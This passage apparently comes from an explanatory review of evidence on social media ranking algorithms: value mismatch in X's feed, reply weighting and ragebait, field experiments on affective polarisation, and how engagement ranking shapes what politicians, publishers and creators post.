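Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the feed's ranking of values with its users' rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Value | User's rank | Feed's rank | Difference squared |
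|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Freedom | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Nature | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Achievement | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation for five items is 1 − 24/20 = −0.2. The mismatch is mild, and the feed still ranks the user's favourite value second.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. X's ranking of those posts did not match their values, with an average correlation of −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

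Participants underestimated it. They thought on average that the feed slightly favoured their values, though Democrats thought so less than Republicans.

### Do angry replies explain the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. When a user argues with a post that offends her, X predicts that she will reply to similar posts. It gives predicted replies a heavy weight, so it shows her more of these posts, and she argues with those too. To look for this pattern, the researchers recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected.

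| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them much less closely. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the institute that partly funded the work, overstates the finding when it claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and most of the rest went to posts that people agreed with.

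The evidence on replies is also limited. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the pattern is based on about 65 replies.

Replies may not fully explain the mismatch between feeds and users' values either. Democrats' replies conflicted only slightly with their values, and less than their feed did. Republicans' replies matched their values slightly, but their feed in the main study did not. X also predicts whether users will click or linger on a post, which these figures leave out.

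Another possibility is that Republican values are more common in popular posts on X. Across X, the posts that drew the most engagement matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promotes popular posts to everyone, Democrats will get a worse match even if they never argue with anyone. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that he didn't know whether the gap came from the amount of right-wing content or from Democrats' greater readiness to engage with posts they disagree with.

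Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing them, so they can't determine which explanation is right. A test of the reply theory would lower the weight on replies for a random group of users and check whether their feeds moved closer to their values. The study also doesn't show that the mismatch made anyone worse off. Someone who ranks tradition low may still be glad to read a post about it, and the researchers didn't ask users whether they were glad to see the posts. Milli and colleagues did ask about individual tweets and found that users disliked the political ones chosen by the ranking algorithm, which makes it more likely that the mismatch is unwelcome.

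### X's answer

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded on his own account on 18 August 2026. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that X had known that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. He said that X gave the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts in July, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

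Bier's account is stronger evidence for the role of replies than Epstein and colleagues' few dozen examples, because his team could see the whole system. But he didn't define ragebait or give data to support the size of the improvement he reported.

Maria's two posts from the earlier example, with the same chances of a like or a reply, show what the change might do. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, the weights X published in August were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If the boost multiplies the reply part of the score by 15, and nothing else changes, the scores are:

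| Post | Without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.085 | 0.435 |
| A stranger's attack on cyclists | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A friend's attack on cyclists | 0.12 | 1.52 |

The photograph now scores much higher than the stranger's attack, but the same attack posted by a friend scores more than three times as high as the photograph. The change should work if most ragebait comes from strangers, as Bier implied in July. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him saying that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

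Outside evidence on the result is anecdotal. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that, among the first 300 posts in one account's feed, the share from followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% after the July change, but the count didn't measure anger. In *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Engadget's writer saw no improvement in their own feed. Researchers may be able to gather better evidence with the code that X released in August, though Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it leaves out the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules.

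If Bier is right, X's change, like Facebook's cut to its reshare weight, suggests that a company can correct a proxy once it wants to. But the change came more than three years after Twitter revealed how heavily it weighted replies. The new rule is also a proxy, based on the assumption that people want to argue with their friends less than with strangers.

### Asking people what they value

A more direct correction would replace some of the guesswork with what users say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method for asking people how much they care about each of Schwartz's values and factoring the answers into the ranking. Epstein's team has also made a browser extension that reorders feeds by users' stated values.

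Epstein worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that reflect what they already believe. He guesses that many people would choose some variety if asked, but he has no data on this. The simulated Twitter feed gives some reason to doubt his guess, because users who got what they said they wanted saw less content from the other side.

Survey answers are much rarer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict. Commercial pressure is a further obstacle. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that platforms need users to see or click on as many ads as possible. Still, making money and giving users what they want don't always conflict. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can make users more likely to stay.

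Stated preferences may depend on what people are used to. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it.

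The poll fits other explanations equally well. People may use social media more because they enjoy ranked feeds, and Sky TG24 notes that preferences also depend strongly on age. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they became heavy users. If the feed does create the preference, asking people what they want will partly measure the feed's earlier influence on them.

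### Time that people would rather not spend

Engagement can also be a bad proxy for what a user wants when she likes every post she sees. Suppose she plans to spend 60 minutes on a platform and spends 90. The platform counts all 90 minutes as engagement, although she would have chosen to avoid 30 of them. Showing her better posts might make the problem worse by keeping her there longer.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song study phone use as a problem of self-control. One way to test for such a problem is to offer people a way to limit their own future use. People who always do what they planned gain nothing from a limit, so choosing one is evidence that a person expects to give in to temptation. This evidence doesn't rely on an outsider's opinion of how much phone use is good for that person.

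Self-control problems fit the misspecification argument well, as in the earlier model of users with a reflective and an impulsive side. An effective limit can also help a single user, even if all her friends carry on as before.

### When everyone would rather leave

Some people dislike being on a platform but would be worse off if they were the only ones to leave. An experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found people who would pay to have everyone, themselves included, leave a platform, even though they could delete their own accounts for free.

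An invented example shows why it makes sense. Students at a college all use the same app. The figures in the table are in dollars, and zero is how well off a student would be if the app didn't exist.

| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The student stays | −10 | −10 |
| The student leaves | −40 | 0 |

Each student is $10 worse off than if nobody used the app, perhaps because it takes up evenings they used to spend together. But a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations, and is $40 worse off than if nobody used it. Each student therefore stays, and would need at least $30 to quit alone, but would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave.

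Small groups of students can't easily quit the app. If missing out costs $40 times the share of students still on it, leaving becomes the better choice for the rest only after more than three-quarters have left.

Each student in this example knows what they want. Each could think carefully, have perfect self-control and still choose to stay, because staying is the best response to what the others do. A platform that served these considered choices would keep everyone on the app. The harm comes from how each student's presence affects the others, which a target based on individual users' wishes leaves out.

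Better ranking could still reduce the harm. If it made the app worth $8 more to each user, the students would be only $2 worse off than without the app, instead of $10. But each student would then have to be paid $38 rather than $30 to quit alone, so leaving individually would be harder. The app would benefit them overall only if better ranking raised its value by more than $10 per user. Otherwise they need a way to leave together, such as an agreement or a rule that applies to everyone.

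Because of the trap, measuring an app's value one user at a time is also misleading. If a researcher asked each student how much money they would need to quit, the answer would be $30, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the app made each student $30 better off. A company's A/B tests have the same weakness.

This harm differs in both cause and remedy from the harm caused by a mistaken target for individual users. It also doesn't require competition among ideas, since the students could be trapped on an app that carried only party invitations.

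## Field experiments on attitudes and hostility

People can dislike a feed or feel trapped by it without changing their beliefs. The simulations of user tampering assumed that recommendations shift opinions. Milli and colleagues found that ranked political tweets left real readers feeling worse about the other side, but they surveyed readers only immediately after reading. Researchers have looked for longer-lasting effects in randomised trials that run for days or months.

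These experiments usually measure affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing political side. Many surveys measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, which here measure variation between people rather than between tweets. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

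### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. The lead academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw uncivil language less often. But over three months the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, reducing the number of reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either.

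Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry that echo chambers polarize people. They recruited 23,377 American adults. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning for about half of them. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these users saw, or from 143 posts a day to 92.

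The researchers measured eight attitudes after the election, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and found no measurable change in any of them. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any attitude.

One likely reason is that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the 51 posts a day that disappeared were typical, only three or four of them were political. People also get information from television, friends and other websites, and few change their minds during a bitter election. The treated users also slightly offset the change by becoming more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

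Nyhan and colleagues point out two further limits. For ethical reasons they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might polarise people even if a reduction doesn't make them less polarised. The experiment also couldn't undo the effects of years on Facebook. However, they found no sign that the results differed between newer and older accounts, which is weak evidence against a large build-up over time.

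### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the ordinary ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

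If the emergency measures caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, removing them would have left the ranked feed with about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. This estimate is rough because the drop began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But it suggests that the measures could explain a large part of the difference, though not all of it.

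Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024), they stood by their process and findings. Courthouse News reports that they agreed readers shouldn't apply the results to algorithms used outside the study period. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

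The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also weakens the finding on attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary ranking is more inflammatory than its emergency ranking, a comparison with the ordinary feed might have shown an effect. This problem affects Nyhan and colleagues' comparison less, since both of their groups used the ranked feed and the emergency measures presumably applied to both. Their results may still reflect a period when Facebook was calmer than usual.

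Meta's labels are a further weakness. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, objects that such research treats anything the fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. This affects the experiments' measures of misinformation, but not the survey answers about the other party.

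### Switching X's ranking on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments had already used a ranked feed, perhaps for years. Researchers could study people who hadn't on X, because in 2023 its users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X played no part in the study.

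Of these users, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching ranking on for the first group and off for the second. Within each group, they compared users who switched feeds with users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
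| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | No significant effect |
| All views on policy and news combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant effect | No significant effect |

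Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) in brackets. In more familiar terms, people who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely than those who stayed to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The interval is 1.8 to 13 points, so the true effect could be small or quite large. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

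The direction of the shift probably reflects what X was promoting. A conservative post was about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and a liberal post about 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often, and posts from political activists 27% more often. A platform that promoted different material might move people in another direction, or not at all.

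Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of a reverse effect to the accounts that people follow. Someone who discovers and follows a conservative activist through the ranked feed will still see her posts after switching to the chronological feed. The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). By the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts would have made up a larger share of their chronological feeds than of the feeds of people who had never switched, by 9 percentage points, or 60%. Switching ranking off made no significant difference to whom people followed.

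If this is right, the Meta experiments could have missed a real effect of ranking on people's views, because the views had already changed and the chronological feed didn't change them back. It would also help explain why people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, since leaving cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranking.

But nobody in the X experiment switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and then back. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by comparing two groups of people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see. The share of people following any conservative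 account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, which is less than the change in views of Zelensky. New follows may therefore be a better explanation of why an effect would last than of how it arose. A direct test would put chronological users on the ranked feed for seven weeks, move them back, and survey them again some months later.

The experiment comes closer than the simulations to showing that a deployed recommender causes preference shifts. It doesn't show that X's system gained anything by changing people's politics, as user tampering would require. Engagement rose when ranking was on, but posts in the ranked feed were far more popular to begin with, which would be enough to explain the increase.

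Timing may also affect results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed, which increased engagement in about a third of the months examined. If effects vary that much from month to month, findings from a single summer or election season may not hold at other times.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

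A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these could have opposite effects on how people feel. Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) changed the position of only one kind of content. A browser extension found posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them within the feed. Such posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw.

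The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Of these, 727 took part in a trial that reduced their exposure to hostile posts and 529 in a trial that increased it. Participants answered short questions inside the feed and a longer survey the day after the experiment ended. Showing people fewer hostile posts reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. Few participants seemed to have worked out what the researchers changed, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

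This experiment is better evidence than the chronological trials that ranking can affect hostility, because its two groups differed in little besides how much hostile material they saw. It doesn't establish how long the effect lasts, or how much hostility X's own ranking adds, since that depends on how many hostile posts X would show under some other rule.

### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

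YouTube's critics go further, claiming that its recommendations radicalise people by offering one-sided or increasingly extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this claim with 8,883 Americans, using a website that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos.

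In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Some participants always got two recommendations from each side. Others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers then measured views on the issue on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

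These experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and almost all estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where one-sided recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, but whether moderates watched liberal or conservative videos slightly affected their views.

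One-sided recommendations raised the share of videos that partisans chose from their own side by only 6 to 12 percentage points, or about a quarter to half of one video in a session of four choices. A change that small was very unlikely to radicalize participants. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. But their result counts against the claim that one-sided recommendations quickly change most viewers' minds.

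### Six months of friendlier ranking

The largest recent trial ran for much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might reduce conflict, and tested three of the entries along with two of their own. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen users between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

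Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, as they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of growth.

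| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
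| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added reliable news from across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, which makes a fluke less likely, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive if there is no real effect and the tests are independent. The number of survey respondents also fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 before the inauguration in January, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change significantly.

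In the same trial, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so making a feed less divisive doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it. However, participants reported slightly fewer good experiences, and the decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarisation. A company that ranked posts by what each user enjoyed might have rejected it, although it made users less hostile to one another. In this small real-world case, serving each user's wishes seems to conflict with improving public life.

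### The results side by side

| Study | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months in 2020 | Newest posts first | None detected | No detectable change in political attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months in 2020 | About a third less from like-minded sources | None detected | Effects of 0.12 s.d. or more ruled out on eight attitudes |
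| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks in 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | None detected | Views 0.12 s.d. more conservative when switched on (0.04 to 0.21); no reversal when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days in 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | About 2.1 points lower with fewer hostile posts | Few participants noticed the purpose |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube, about 23 minutes | One-sided or increasingly extreme videos | No consistent effect | Policy views moved by 0.05 at most on a scale of 0 to 1 |
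| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, up to 6 months in 2024–25 | Five friendlier algorithms | 0.027 s.d. lower (p < 0.05), or 1.5 points | No significant change in support for political violence |

Some studies may have found an effect on hostility while others didn't because they changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts by a third, which lowered the uncivil share of Facebook feeds only from 3.15% to 2.81%, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts that made up a tenth of the feed. People's feelings about the other party seem to depend more on how much hostility they see than on whether their feeds agree with them. This explanation is tentative, because the success of Add News doesn't fit it neatly and the studies also differ in platform and year. The size of the studies doesn't explain the different results, since Nyhan and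 colleagues calculated that they could detect a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations among their participants, which is smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues found.

All the effects are small. They are far from the mass radicalisation that some critics describe, and they don't suggest an approaching catastrophe. But the experiments changed the feeds of individuals whose friends, colleagues and local politicians mostly kept their usual ones, so the results don't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

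### What trials on individuals miss

People pick up hostility from what they see on their own screens and from one another. These trials leave out the second effect for the same reason that platforms' own tests do. Suppose a ranked feed raises a user's hostility by d points through what she sees herself, and by a further s points if everyone she knows uses the same feed. In a trial, the friends of both groups keep the old feed, so the difference between the groups doesn't include s. The numbers below are invented.

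| Direct effect d | Social effect s | What the trial measures | Effect of changing everyone's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have a helpful social effect, because less polarised people share less polarising posts. If so, their 1.5-point effect would underestimate what a platform could achieve. Their extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A trial of this size also gives people who post no reason to write differently, since almost all of their readers still have the old ranking.

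Slow effects are just as hard to detect. If ranked feeds had caused the entire 0.6-point annual rise in American polarisation, at a steady pace, seven weeks of ranking would add only about 0.08 points and three months about 0.15. The trial by Stray and colleagues, one of the largest so far, detected an effect ten times bigger than that. An effect that builds up over a decade could therefore matter a great deal to a country without being detected in any experiment in the table.

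For the same reason, a null result isn't evidence of hidden harm. A trial could find no effect whether a platform does serious damage through friends and norms or does none. The null results do make large, fast, direct effects unlikely, and people who blame feeds for polarisation now have to show that slower or more social effects exist. Researchers could look for these by assigning whole schools or towns to different feeds, so that friends change together, or by following new users for years from the day they join.

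## Studies of what ranking does to the people who post

A distinct prediction of the argument from selection is that if ranking gives some kinds of post more reach, people will post more of them. That would change the supply of posts for everyone, even if no reader changed their mind. Trials on individual feeds can't show whether ranking changes what people post.

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) treats engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the available information gradually changes. He thinks this explains how ranking can do serious harm even when experiments on attitudes have mixed results, since those experiments study only readers. He argues for this without presenting a dataset. The political scientist Kevin Munger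 also thinks that the feedback audiences give to producers is "by far the largest effect", but he is reasoning from a model.

Ranking could change the mix of posts in two ways. People could learn to post whatever gets rewarded, or those who already post that way could gain followers while others lose interest and leave. Researchers can tell these apart by following the same people over time.

### Learning to express outrage

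In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for social learning on Twitter. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at something the writer considers morally wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

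Brady and colleagues compared how much outrage each user expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, follower count, recent outrage and feedback on other tweets. When feedback on outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more of it the next day. The researchers call the effect small but expect it to matter more for people such as political leaders, whose feedback can jump much further. If each doubling had the same effect, a tenfold jump would add about 7–10%.

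Users who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback. Learning theory predicts this, because these users would already have made their largest adjustments. The daily figure may therefore understate how much they had changed since joining. The effect also seems fairly specific to outrage, since feedback on negative tweets in general had a smaller effect on the politically engaged users and no detectable effect on the others.

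These data can't rule out every other explanation. A personal quarrel, for example, might bring a user more likes one day and make them angrier the next. So Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, where positive feedback made people more likely to express outrage later. The experiments were small and artificial, but they support the view that feedback causes some of the change.

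People also picked up outrage from others in their networks. In more ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less influence on whether users expressed it. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that people with moderate networks were particularly sensitive to feedback. Ranking might therefore also affect what people write by filling their feeds with outrage until it seems normal.

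Likes and shares come from readers, but ranking affects them by determining how many people see a post. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed favoured angry tweets. Brady and colleagues didn't vary the ranking, so they can't say how much of the reward for outrage came from Twitter's algorithm and how much from readers who would have liked the same tweets in any feed.

### Rudeness in Congress

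*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress wrote between 2009 and 2019. A Google program estimated how likely a reader was to find each tweet rude or disrespectful, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5. Rude tweets got more likes and retweets, and politicians became ruder after periods when their rude tweets had done especially well.

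Rudeness also rose within individual politicians' accounts, so the rise in the average can't be entirely due to rude members replacing polite ones who retired. Such replacement would have raised the average without anyone learning anything.

Other causes clearly contributed too. Tweets by ordinary Americans became 28% ruder over the same decade, from 21.1 to 27.0, although the rise among politicians remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The increase in Congress was steepest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of their reactions to President Trump. Twitter's ranked feed can't explain the early years because Twitter introduced it only in 2016, as Narayanan notes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Before then, users saw posts and retweets from the accounts they followed. Frimer and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that audiences select for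 rudeness than that ranking does.

The average tweet from Congress was still fairly mild in 2019. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, said in the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time* that their work couldn't establish whether the decline in civility was good or bad. Rude language can help a politician make a moral point or mobilise supporters, but it can also make compromise harder.

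A more recent study, Ramaswamy and Bailey's *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (2026), found that politicians don't chase engagement in everything they post. It examined over 3.4 million tweets by candidates for Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education, but candidates wrote mostly about the issues voters cared about most. Even those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them, and neither were challengers, who badly need attention.

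Candidates hold back partly because a divisive subject earns less engagement the more they return to it. But such subjects still usually earned more engagement than the voters' priorities did, so Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates also hold back because they want to seem authentic and electable. The two studies of politicians are compatible, because a candidate can be rude while discussing a voter priority such as health care. Creators who earn a living from views and never face an election have less reason to hold back.

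A feed can become more divisive even if what people post stays the same. Suppose a tenth of candidates' tweets are on divisive subjects, and each gets three times as many views as any other tweet. Those tweets then make up a quarter of all views. Ramaswamy and Bailey's results fit this pattern, in which audiences skew the debate more than candidates do.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

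Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, and some people who post there described how they responded. The company wanted its main feed to favour exchanges between friends and family over material from publishers and brands. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that such material was less good for users' well-being. The new target, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for each kind of response. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that a like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with substantial text was worth 30.

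Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email that year. The Wall Street Journal, which obtained internal Facebook documents quoting the email, reports that he pointed to a BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The post received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. Newser's summary of the Journal's report, *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, says that Peretti's staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

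Facebook's own researchers similarly wrote that the changes were making the feed "an angrier place", and that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew the comments and reactions that the formula rewarded. Staff also warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Political parties told the company much the same. When a Facebook team made a research trip to the European Union, politicians there said the change had altered politics "for the worse", and Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) described the team's April 2019 document about the trip. According to Newser, parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook. The word "forced" suggests competition,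 since a party that stayed positive could have lost reach to its rivals.

These accounts don't include measurements of what parties posted. Polskie Radio reports that the researcher who described Poland's "civil war" relied on conversations with political operatives and named no parties. Politicians also benefit from blaming Facebook for their own negative campaigns, and BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience. Still, the complaints came from several countries and matched what Facebook's staff were finding. They are the most direct evidence here that a change in ranking changed what people posted, though a count of negative posts by the same parties before and after 2018 would be much stronger evidence.

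In 2020 Facebook cut the five-point weight on reshares to 1.5. Newser says Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because he worried they would reduce engagement. Facebook publicly defended the 2018 changes, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The News Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, quotes Facebook spokesman Andy Stone as saying that divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That may well be true of divisions in society, but it doesn't address the claim that parties changed what they posted.

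### Creators who compete for engagement

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this kind of competition. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality (q) and how many "gaming tricks" (g) to put into it. Tricks include clickbait headlines and offensive language. Users like quality and dislike tricks, but both increase engagement, and tricks are cheaper. In a simple version of the model,

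engagement = q + g

value to the user = 1 + q − g

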